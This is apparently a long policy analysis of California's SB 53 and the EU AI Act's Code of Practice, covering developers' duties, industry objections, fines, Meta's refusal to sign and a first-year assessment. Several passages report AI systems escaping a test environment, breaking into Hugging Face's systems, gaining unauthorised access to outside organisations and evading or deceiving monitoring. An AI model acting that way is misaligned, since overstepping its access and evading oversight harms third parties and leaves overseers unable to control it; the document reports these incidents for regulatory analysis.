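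The audit provision was the furthest from what companies were doing. None of the eight companies in the December 2025 safety index had commissioned independent experts to check its safety evaluations. Removing the provision therefore made Wiener's claim that the bill codified voluntary commitments more accurate than it had been in July. His office used almost the same words for this claim in the July release and in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published after the legislature passed the bill.

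The expert report supports the final law less fully than its supporters suggest. The experts warned against thresholds based on developer size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. The legislature adopted a revenue threshold anyway and then raised it fivefold. The experts also stressed independent evaluation, which the audits would have provided. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, and that objection applies at least as strongly to SB 53. He may have found this easier to accept in a law that mostly requires disclosure. However, SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the thresholds.

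### The seven duties

In the table below, "made compulsory" means that most of the covered companies were already doing what the clause requires, and outsiders could observe it. "Made enforceable" means that most had promised to do it, or said they did, but no regulator could penalise them for failing. The comparison is mainly with the five American developers in the December 2025 index, which are also the five the law most clearly covers.

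| Duty | Who has it | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Common practice made compulsory |
| Follow the framework | Large frontier developers | Common practice made enforceable |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones only | Common practice made compulsory, but the deadline is new for several |
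| Report critical incidents within 15 days | All frontier developers | New for nearly everyone |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | New for nearly everyone |
| Provide an anonymous whistleblower channel | Large frontier developers | Common practice made enforceable, with new procedures |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Common practice made enforceable |

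Wiener's claim best fits the duty to publish a framework. All five companies had published one, and each framework set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The statute lists ten topics that a framework must cover, and most were familiar, such as thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased weights. The topic with the weakest precedent is the risk from a company's own use of its models, including the chance that a model evades the company's oversight. METR did not treat this as a separate element when it compared the frameworks of twelve companies, so its comparison can't show the topic was common.

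The duty is also easy to satisfy formally. A developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but according to the September committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards, and companies only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company that never used outside assessors could probably comply on that topic by saying so.

SB 53 makes it a legal duty for companies to follow their own frameworks. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked little beyond criticism. Companies commonly promised to follow their frameworks, but nobody outside the companies can say how often they did. The clause also places a heavier burden on companies that make more precise commitments, contrary to the argument about laggards. A developer with forty precise commitments can break the law in far more ways than one with a few vague paragraphs. This gives companies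 more reason to put ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

With each new model, every frontier developer must publish seven basic items, including the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Companies already published such documents for their main models, though Meta's report on Llama 4 gave little detail on methods.

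What several of them did not do was publish on time. The law requires the report before or at the moment of release. Three cases from 2025 show how that would have worked:

- **Grok 4.** With training compute of about 5 × 10²⁶, the model is well above the threshold, so xAI's six-week delay would have been a violation.
- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** The statute exempts models that a company shares primarily for development or evaluation. Google might have used that exemption to defend its three-week delay, since it had called the model experimental, but it is hard to see how it could cover a release to the general public. Google could also have argued that the model was below the compute threshold, since Epoch has no firm estimate for it.
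- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI's own judgement that the model was not at the frontier would not have excused the missing system card. The company would have had to show that the model used no more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the training of any earlier model on which it was built.

A company keeps some discretion over updates to existing models. It needs a new report only for a "substantially modified" version, and its own framework describes how it decides what is substantial.

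No American state had required developers to report safety incidents before SB 53, although signatories to the European Code's safety chapter had promised the EU something similar. Developers must report a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical incident is so narrow that they will rarely have to do either. The July text would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, but the final text does not. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, OpenAI had to report it to the state only if the incident injured someone, caused more than $1 billion in damage, or involved deception of OpenAI's monitoring that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

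Wiener's office described the clause on deceptive models as a "world-first requirement". It gave the example of a developer that discovers during routine testing that its model is lying about how well the controls against helping to build a bioweapon are working. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments include a promise to report such behaviour, so the claim that SB 53 codifies existing commitments is wrong for this clause.

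The summaries on internal use have even less precedent. A large developer must send them to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing, and they may cover models the public has never seen. Anthropic's regular risk reports cover some internal models, but the company promised them only after the law took effect, so they are not evidence of earlier practice. The wording may also leave a gap, because the law requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, and a developer that did very few assessments would have little to send.

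All five American companies already had some internal channel for reporting concerns, but SB 53 specifies how the channel must work. Employees must be able to report anonymously, the company must send monthly updates to the person who reported, and directors and officers must see the reports at least quarterly, unless they are the ones accused. Few companies are likely to have had all of this in place. A separate rule, which applies to every frontier developer, forbids retaliation against employees who report a danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. It protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on older California law, which protects people who report violations of the law.

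Nobody can measure how often companies made false statements before 2026, but none claimed a right to mislead the public. The new prohibition is broader than the duty to follow a framework, because it covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. Statements in a voluntary policy, a blog post or an interview could be covered, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Anthropic does not have to keep the promises in its voluntary policy, but it may not misrepresent how it is managing catastrophic risk while that policy is in force. Separating legal from voluntary documents therefore protects a company less than it appears to.

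Wiener's claim is accurate for the two publishing duties, except for the deadline for model reports. Brookings' wording fits the duties to follow the framework and to tell the truth, where the main evidence was the companies' own word. Neither description fits the incident reports or the internal-use summaries.

### What the companies and their associations wanted

The industry's objections are an independent check on this classification. If the law only required what companies were already doing, their associations should have had little to object to except the principle.

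The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet wrote a joint letter opposing the bill unless legislators amended it. In the extracts the committee printed, they did not object to publishing a framework or a model report as such. They called quarterly summaries of internal risk unnecessary and feared that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from the state. They saw no reason for one industry to have special whistleblower rules. They wanted more flexibility on incident reports, because a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. They also disliked having to justify each redaction. Most of these complaints concern duties that were new or came with new procedures.

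They also argued, like the governor's experts, that the law should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and gave the same example, DeepSeek. They asked legislators to make clear that a developer is not responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified, which matters most to companies that release their weights. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct a mistake before being penalized.

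The associations' point about scope is good, but it supports a wider law, and they had an obvious interest in narrowing this one. Their complaint about paperwork is weaker, since the statute ties the penalty to the severity of the violation. A right to correct mistakes would have been reasonable for a missing contact address but much less so for a late risk report, because a company could have released a model, waited for a complaint and published the report within the 60 days.

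The committee's register lists nine opponents, five outright and four unless the bill is amended, while the committee's summary names only five. The outright opponents include the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association. Anthropic, listed as a supporter, is the only frontier developer on the register. In its letter, Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. It also praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure where SB 1047 had relied on "prescriptive technical mandates".

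According to Brookings, OpenAI and Google did not oppose the law, but both stressed that federal rules should override state rules to avoid a patchwork. This objection differs from Meta's to the European Code, since a company can think every duty in SB 53 is reasonable and still not want to comply with fifty versions of it.

Meta registered no position on SB 53 with the committee. It had lobbied against SB 1047, arguing that the safety requirements were too broad and could hinder innovation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). In 2025 it also called for federal law to override state rules on AI. The institute counts CCIA among the affiliated groups through which Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act, and CCIA signed the joint letter against SB 53. Meta may therefore have shared the letter's objections, but an association represents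 many members, so its letter doesn't establish Meta's view. The institute found no public position on SB 53 from xAI.

There is therefore little direct evidence of what the companies that had to change the most under SB 53 thought of it. More of the direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to change the least, than from any other company.

### The burden on two companies

There appears to be no public estimate of the cost of complying with SB 53, so these figures are assumptions chosen to show how the burden differs between companies. Suppose two companies each earn $500 million a year, release four new models a year and pay $10,000 for a week of a specialist's time. One, the leader, already publishes a framework and detailed system cards. The other, the laggard, has published nothing but has some internal test results it can use.

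| Task in the first year | Leader, staff-weeks | Laggard, staff-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | 8 | 50 |
| Reports on four models | 4 | 60 |
| Incident procedure | 6 | 10 |
| Quarterly internal-use summaries | 8 | 24 |
| Whistleblower channel | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 154 |
| Cost | $300,000 | $1.54 million |

The laggard has to do about five times as much new work as the leader, as supporters of the law would expect. The framework and the model reports, which codify existing practice, account for 110 of the laggard's 154 weeks (71%) but only 12 of the leader's 30 (40%). The other three rows cover the new parts of the law, where the leader had less existing practice to build on. They account for the leader's other 18 weeks and the laggard's other 44.

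Both totals are small, at 0.3% of revenue for the laggard and 0.06% for the leader. Delay could cost the laggard far more. If finishing its report held back a model for two weeks, and the model would have earned $5 million a week, the laggard would postpone $10 million of revenue, more than six times its staff costs for the year. A company that already finished its reports before launch would lose nothing. On these assumptions, meeting the deadline burdens laggards more than writing any of the documents.

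The statute sets no minimum standard for tests, so the laggard could also spend much less by writing a short framework, running a few inexpensive tests and summarising them accurately. Its costs might then approach the leader's, and the public would mainly learn that the company had done very little.

No company covered by SB 53 is known to have started from nothing, so the actual difference in burden is likely to be smaller than in this example. xAI, for instance, already had a framework, and its largest adjustment was probably to publish model cards on time.

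### A fine of 0.2% of revenue

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, with revenue of $500 million, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The earlier maximum of $10 million would have been 2% for the smaller company. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

In the example above, the laggard saves $1.54 million in its first year by ignoring the law, so a single fine would not deter it even if it were certain, but several fines might. Over the year it would fail to publish one framework and four model reports and fail to send four quarterly summaries. If a court treated each failure as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $9 million. Even if the attorney general took action in only one such case in four, the expected penalty would be $2.25 million, more than the company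 saved. The statute does not explain how to count violations that continue for months, so the size of the penalty depends largely on how the courts read "per violation".

The fine deters a company least when it has the most to gain from breaking its framework. A company that launched two weeks early by skipping a safeguard its framework required would bring forward $10 million of revenue and risk a $1 million fine. A developer that follows its framework anyway probably does so for other reasons, such as its reputation, customers or employees. As Wiener's office pointed out, SB 53 also creates no new liability for harm that a model causes, so the penalty would not grow if the missing safeguard led to a disaster.

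Smaller frontier developers must publish basic reports, disclose incidents and avoid false statements, but they face no fine under the text that AGORA reproduces, because its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Employees of any frontier developer can still sue over retaliation. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

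Deterrence also depends on whether anyone would notice a violation. The public can see when a framework is missing or a model card is late, and a large company may publish to avoid embarrassment. An unreported incident is much harder to discover, and the attorney general would usually need an employee to come forward. The whistleblower rules are therefore more important than the fine for enforcing the new duties.

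## Handling a developer that does not sign: the European Union's procedure

California wrote SB 53's duties into the statute, so the companies it covers have nothing to sign or refuse. In the European Union, the AI Act places broad duties on every "provider" (a company that puts a model on the European market), and the Code describes one detailed way to meet them. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025 but is still bound by the Act, so its case tests what a regulator can do about such a company.

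### What the Act requires

The amount of computing used in training determines most of a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model also carries systemic risk. A model below that threshold is still classed as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", or if the Commission designates it. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

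| Duty | Models | Exemption for open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request | All general-purpose models | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Inform businesses that build on the model | All general-purpose models | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | All general-purpose models | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
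| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All general-purpose models | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | All general-purpose models | No |
| Notify the Commission of the model | Systemic risk only | No |
| Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks | Systemic risk only | No |
| Record and report serious incidents | Systemic risk only | No |
| Secure the model and its physical infrastructure | Systemic risk only | No |

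Of these documents, only the training summary has to be public. The AI Office receives most of its information in confidence, whereas SB 53 makes developers publish their frameworks and model reports.

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may argue that the model carries no systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission treats these as ways to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

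Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025. Because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, a company that kept improving a model from early 2025 might claim the 2027 deadline for versions it released in 2026. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) noted that the Act does not make clear whether a provider loses the extra time by making such changes, and thought the guidelines only partly answered the question.

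### What a signature changes

Signing the Code does not change a company's duties, but the European Commission then focuses on checking whether the company follows the Code. If the Commission later fines the company, it may treat the measures the company took under the Code as a mitigating factor. A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's answers to common questions.

Signing the Code gives a company some predictability, but it can also make the company easier to hold to account. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while signatories to the safety chapter accepted fixed limits, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If Meta reported such a breach after ten days, it could argue that the delay was justified, whereas a signatory would have missed a deadline it had agreed to.

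The European Commission promised to be lenient with signatories in the first year, when it had no power to fine anyone. The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned that this promise could create a two-tier system, since companies that did not sign had no such protection, but without fines the difference was smaller than the warning suggests. Signatories probably gained more from the Commission's offer to work closely with them so that their new models reached the market without delay.

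The Commission could also give the Code "general validity" across the Union by approving it through an implementing act, a type of binding EU measure. The guidelines do not explain how this would affect a company that had refused to sign.

### The steps for a company outside the Code

The Commission has promised a staged approach that starts with informal cooperation. For a non-signatory whose model carries systemic risk, the procedure is roughly as follows.

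1. **Notification.** The company tells the Commission about the model within two weeks of knowing that it will pass the compute threshold. Because developers plan their computing in advance, this can happen before training starts.
2. **Explanation.** The company reports its safety measures to the AI Office and explains how they satisfy the Act. The comparison with the Code described earlier is one way to do this.
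3. **Requests for information.** The Commission can demand documents and answers under Article 91. A company that sends false, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine for that alone.
4. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92 the Commission can test the model or have others test it, and can require the company to provide access. Refusing access is another ground for a fine.
5. **Dialogue and orders.** The Commission can order the company to comply, reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. A structured dialogue normally comes first, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding, as Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, explains.
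6. **Fines.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, since 3% of €500 million is €15 million. A company with turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so even a small chance of a large European fine would deter such a company more than the certainty of a Californian one.

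Signatories are subject to the same powers, but a non-signatory provides a separate explanation and probably receives more requests, because the AI Office starts out knowing less about how the company works. A business that builds on a general-purpose model can also alert the Commission to problems by lodging a formal complaint against the model's provider, whether or not the provider signed.

### The Muse models

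Meta released Muse Spark, the first of its current family of models, in April 2026. The Muse models therefore almost certainly do not qualify for the 2027 deadline, and since August the Commission has been able to enforce the duties that apply to them. Those duties depend on how powerful each model is and, for the weaker ones, on whether Meta publishes the weights.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Weights | Probable position under the Act |
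|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Withheld | All duties if it carries systemic risk |
| Glimmer | August | Published | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Undecided at release | All duties if it carries systemic risk |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Withheld | All duties |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Published | Depends on its licence, compute and capabilities |

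**Muse Wonder** is the clearest case. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta describes the model as equal to ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal work, but published no benchmarks. That description is close to the Act's test for systemic risk, which is whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Meta would have trouble denying to the Commission that the model is at the frontier while making that claim to investors. The likely amount of computing also suggests that the model meets the test, since Epoch AI estimates that even the older Llama 4 Behemoth was about five times over the European threshold.

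If Muse Wonder carries systemic risk, its developer would keep all its duties even if it published the model's weights. But publishing them would weaken the Commission's strongest power, which is to order a recall, because a recall does little about copies that people have already downloaded.

**Glimmer**, at the other end of the range, is probably below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It has 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Meta made it by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and the Commission does not count the computing that went into the larger model. For a standard language model, the Commission estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text used in training. By that formula, Meta would have had to train Glimmer on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. The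 largest training set among the Commission's examples has 36 trillion. Meta would also have to count any computing that Muse Spark used to generate private training data.

Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. If Meta has also published enough about Glimmer's architecture and use, the exemption applies. The exemption makes little difference, however, because Meta must still produce a copyright policy and a training summary for Glimmer, and it needs a European representative for its closed models anyway.

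**Muse Spark Open** is harder to classify, because publishing a model's weights is not enough to make it open source under the Act. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires very large users to ask for separate permission. A model also does not qualify if people can reach it only through the developer's own paid platform. Even a model that qualifies loses the exemption once it carries systemic risk. Meta describes Muse Spark Open as less advanced than Muse Wonder, which would help Meta contest a systemic-risk classification if the training passed 10²⁵ operations.

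Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced with this release that the company will generally keep its most powerful models closed, for reasons of safety and capability. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, observes that the Act's exemption is built around the same split between weaker open models and closed frontier models. This does not show that the Act influenced Meta, because the exemption spares a company some paperwork, while keeping a frontier model closed protects a business in which Meta has invested hundreds of billions of dollars. In early September, Meta had still not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

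All this applies only to models that Meta offers in Europe. A model counts as offered if Meta sells access to it there through a programming interface or builds it into one of its own products there, such as the Muse agent that Muse Wonder is due to power. Meta could avoid the duties by keeping a model out of the EU entirely, including out of its own European services.

Those services give the AI Office another basis for supervising Meta. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that an EU regulation of July 2026 made the Commission the sole supervisor of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI features in the largest online platforms. Facebook and Instagram are among those platforms. The regulation adds powers of inspection and recurring penalties for such systems, so Meta must deal with the AI Office whether or not it signs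 the Code.

### What Meta has told the AI Office

There appears to be no public record of what Meta has told the AI Office about its Muse models. Meta should have notified the Commission if Muse Wonder was going to pass the threshold, and should have explained how its measures satisfy the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* directs non-signatories to send that explanation through a secure platform that keeps it confidential. Meta may have filed a thorough comparison with the Code, a short letter or nothing.

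Silence is therefore weak evidence against Meta. The training summary is a better test, because the Act requires Meta to publish one for every general-purpose model it puts on the European market. If a Muse model were on sale in Europe without a summary, anyone could see the breach.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff in late July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said it had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv interviewed Virkkunen for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques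 de sécurité*, which adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They included developers that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions.

Virkkunen explained that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen likewise reports that most of the requests went to companies without such informal contact. The Commission seems to have chosen companies based on whether they were talking to it rather than whether they had signed. A non-signatory that cooperates may therefore receive fewer requests than a signatory that does not respond to the Commission.

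OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole Code. In October the Commission demanded information from them after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. One was the attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI system. In another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts a Euronews report.

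In November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

These requests show that signing the Code does not protect a company from scrutiny after an incident. The obvious reason for questioning OpenAI and Anthropic is that their models attacked other organisations, so the requests are not evidence that signatories attract more scrutiny. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in these cases. One difficulty may be that the duties fall on providers of models on the European market, while the attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment. The Commission's guidelines support a broad reading,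 because they treat development as part of a model's life.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By early December, no such order or fine under these rules was publicly known.

### Whether refusing has cost Meta anything

Meta has faced no clear public consequences for refusing the Code. The Commission had warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information, but outsiders cannot tell whether Meta has received more. Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked in August whether the Commission had been in touch. Four signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, did not answer either.

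The largest visible European case against Meta is unrelated to the Code. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) dates the start of the investigation to April 2024, more than a year before the Code existed, so the investigation could not have begun as a response to Meta's refusal to sign.

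By not signing the Code, Meta has lost some influence over it, though the AI Office may still compare Meta's measures with it. The signatories set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the Code, and the European Commission describes the taskforce as a body of signatories. The Commission will also share updates of the Code with signatories for consideration.

Not signing probably has other costs for Meta. Its lawyers and engineers have to justify its own methods, but Meta does not publish what that work costs. If the Commission ever fined Meta, the company could not cite measures taken under the Code as a mitigating factor. For example, a 10% discount on a €1.5 billion fine would be worth €150 million, though the Commission has not announced any standard discount.

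Release dates could provide better evidence. If Meta's models regularly reached Europe later than the United States, and comparable signatories' models did not, refusing to sign might be delaying Meta's releases. One would still have to rule out other causes, such as European privacy law. Enforcement has run for only four months, so the lack of a visible penalty does not mean that refusing has no consequences.

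### A choice of method and a chance to delay

The EU procedure gives companies a real choice of method, and there are good reasons to allow one. The Commission acknowledges that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators may use inconsistent methods at first. A company might also find a better way to test a model than the one in the Code, and a law that fixed the method would prevent the company from relying on it.

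Signing is somewhat easier, though. William Fry's commentary describes the Code as close to a baseline for proving compliance. A company that does not sign has to persuade a regulator that already considers the Code adequate that its own measures also comply, and the suggested way to do this is to compare them with the Code.

The same freedom gives a non-signatory a chance to delay. The guidelines set no date by which it must explain its methods. If the explanation is poor, the Commission may have to send a request, press for an answer, test the model and hold a dialogue before it orders any change. If each of these stages took three months, the process would take a year. Meta claimed frontier status for three successive Muse models between April and October 2026, so it might have replaced a model before the Commission finished the process.

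Giving a model a new name does not always restart the process, because the Commission treats versions from one pre-training run as the same model. Weak security or poor monitoring would also carry over from one model to the next. Signatories can be slow too, as the Commission found when OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents fell short. Unlike a signatory, however, a developer that refuses to sign gains the time officials need to understand its unfamiliar method before they can find fault with it.

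That advantage grows if officials cannot check what a company tells them. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which campaigners and researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations about matters such as computing and test results. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations. Meta itself supplies the compute figure that triggers notification of a Muse model, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

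With only one large American developer refusing to sign, 36 evaluators can probably manage the extra work. They would struggle if several more frontier developers left the Code and each defended its own method, as any signatory is free to do. The Commission could reduce the incentive to leave by revising its guidelines to set a firm deadline for a non-signatory's explanation. A company could still choose its own method but would gain less time by doing so.

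## Checking whom California's law changed in its first year

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, long enough for a first check of the prediction that it mainly changes laggards. All seven large American developers were already on METR's December 2025 list of companies with frameworks, so none could provide the simplest confirmation by publishing its first framework in January 2026. Any effect therefore has to show in what the frameworks contain, when companies publish them, and whether companies follow them.

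### Separating the law from other causes

One simple measure is how many of the statute's ten required topics a company's framework covered before and after the law took effect. If a laggard goes from five topics to nine and a leader from nine to ten, the laggard has gained three more, as the prediction implies. But the leader could not have gained more than one, so this measure would favour the prediction even if the law caused both companies equal trouble. A researcher should also count new procedures and new promises, where a leader has as much room to change as a laggard.

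The laggard might have added some of its four new topics without SB 53. The best way to estimate how many would be to compare it with a similar company that has to meet the European duties but not the Californian ones. If that company's framework went from five topics to seven over the same period, the laggard would probably have added two of its four without the California law.

Mistral is the nearest real example. It signed the Code, had no framework at the end of 2025, and is not among the developers Epoch AI estimates to be above California's threshold. It came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which suggests that European duties alone do not bring a company up to the level of the American leaders. This is weak evidence because the institute did not grade Mistral in December 2025, so there is no earlier score for comparison.

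European law is also a better explanation for some changes than for others. The AI Act lets providers keep most safety documents confidential, so if Meta starts publishing test methods that it used to leave out, California's law is a more likely cause than the European one.

Customer demand is another possible cause, since businesses may want to see safety documents before they pay for access to Meta's closed models. Companies can also change their rules after an incident. OpenAI is rewriting its rules because its AI agents escaped a test environment in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In a before-and-after comparison that ran to the end of the year, those revisions would wrongly count as effects of SB 53.

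### What the developers have published

The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published new frameworks or expanded old ones as American and European deadlines approached, though it thought the documents had little force. This doesn't fit the prediction well, since the leaders revised their documents too. Either set of deadlines could have caused the changes.

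Anthropic had said that it already followed the practices SB 53 requires, so its compliance framework must largely describe existing practices under a new title. Its regular risk reports are new, but it promised them in its voluntary policy. Its earlier commitment to pause is missing.

**OpenAI** wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both California and the European Union, so the document alone doesn't show which law prompted a given passage. OpenAI now leads the institute's ranking for risk assessment because it runs a broader set of evaluations and works with a varied group of outside testers. SB 53 does not require outside testing, so it is at most an indirect cause of that lead.

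Of the companies that lagged, **Meta** is the most likely to have changed because of the law. Thin reporting was one of its main weaknesses in 2025, and it published safety reports in April 2026. Its framework was already among the most complete, so any improvement is more likely to be in the reports on its models. But the timing also fits two other explanations, because Meta released the closed model Muse Spark in the same month and had European duties to meet for it.

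**Google and xAI** were both late to publish model reports in 2025, so the useful comparison for them is between the date the public first gets access to a model and the date of its report. Anyone could notice another delay like the one for Grok 4, and watchdog groups were looking for violations within weeks of the law taking effect. No prominent complaint about lateness seems to have appeared, which is mild evidence that both companies have become more prompt.

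**Microsoft and Amazon** are harder to assess because the institute grades neither company and it is uncertain whether either has trained a model large enough for SB 53 to apply. A new document from one of them could therefore be a precaution, a response to European regulation or an ordinary revision.

According to Axios, reviewers for the index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. SB 53 does not forbid this, so the law may have kept companies publishing even as they weakened their commitments.

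### Grades before and after

The institute's two latest editions give a rough before-and-after comparison. The December grades are based on evidence from 2025, and the summer grades came out six months after SB 53 took effect.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Covered by SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Very probably |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Very probably |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Very probably |
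| Meta | D, sixth of eight | Fourth of nine | Very probably |
| xAI | D, fourth of eight | F, seventh of nine | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | Not on public estimates |

In *It's 'kind of jarring'*, Kulp (2025) listed Meta, DeepSeek and xAI among the companies with some of the worst grades in the December edition. If SB 53 mainly raised the grades of the weakest companies, Meta and xAI should both have improved compared with DeepSeek. Meta did, but xAI fell to a failing grade along with DeepSeek.

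Even Meta's rise may be smaller than it looks. Four companies shared a D in December, so a small change in score could move any of them several places, and xAI's fall accounts for one of the two places Meta gained. The three leaders are still far from an A, which is worth 4. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic at 2.66, OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01.

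These grades also cover much that SB 53 does not. In January 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta demanded that xAI stop the creation and spread of sexual deepfakes made with its chatbot Grok, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). A scandal of that kind could lower a company's grade even as its framework improved. The fall in xAI's grade is therefore a reason to doubt the prediction, but it does not disprove it.

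### A second California law as a comparison

Another California transparency law, AB 2013, took effect on the same day as SB 53. It requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block it. According to Sokhansanj's commentary on the case, xAI argues that the law takes trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in violation of the First. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their disclosures and had not sued.

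This fits the argument about laggards much better. Leading companies complied with a modest duty, and a company with a weaker record found the same duty burdensome enough to challenge in court. But a developer that does poorly on safety can still sincerely object to revealing its data, and California had not enforced the law when xAI sued.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has taken the case to an appeals court. Legal experts fear that a broad ruling could undermine other AI transparency laws too, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. In that event a single laggard would have released the leaders from their duties as well as itself.

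### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 was against OpenAI, one of the leading companies. In February 2026 the Midas Project claimed that it had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes GPT‑5.3‑Codex as the first model the company treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires models with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing the model (Fortune, 2026).

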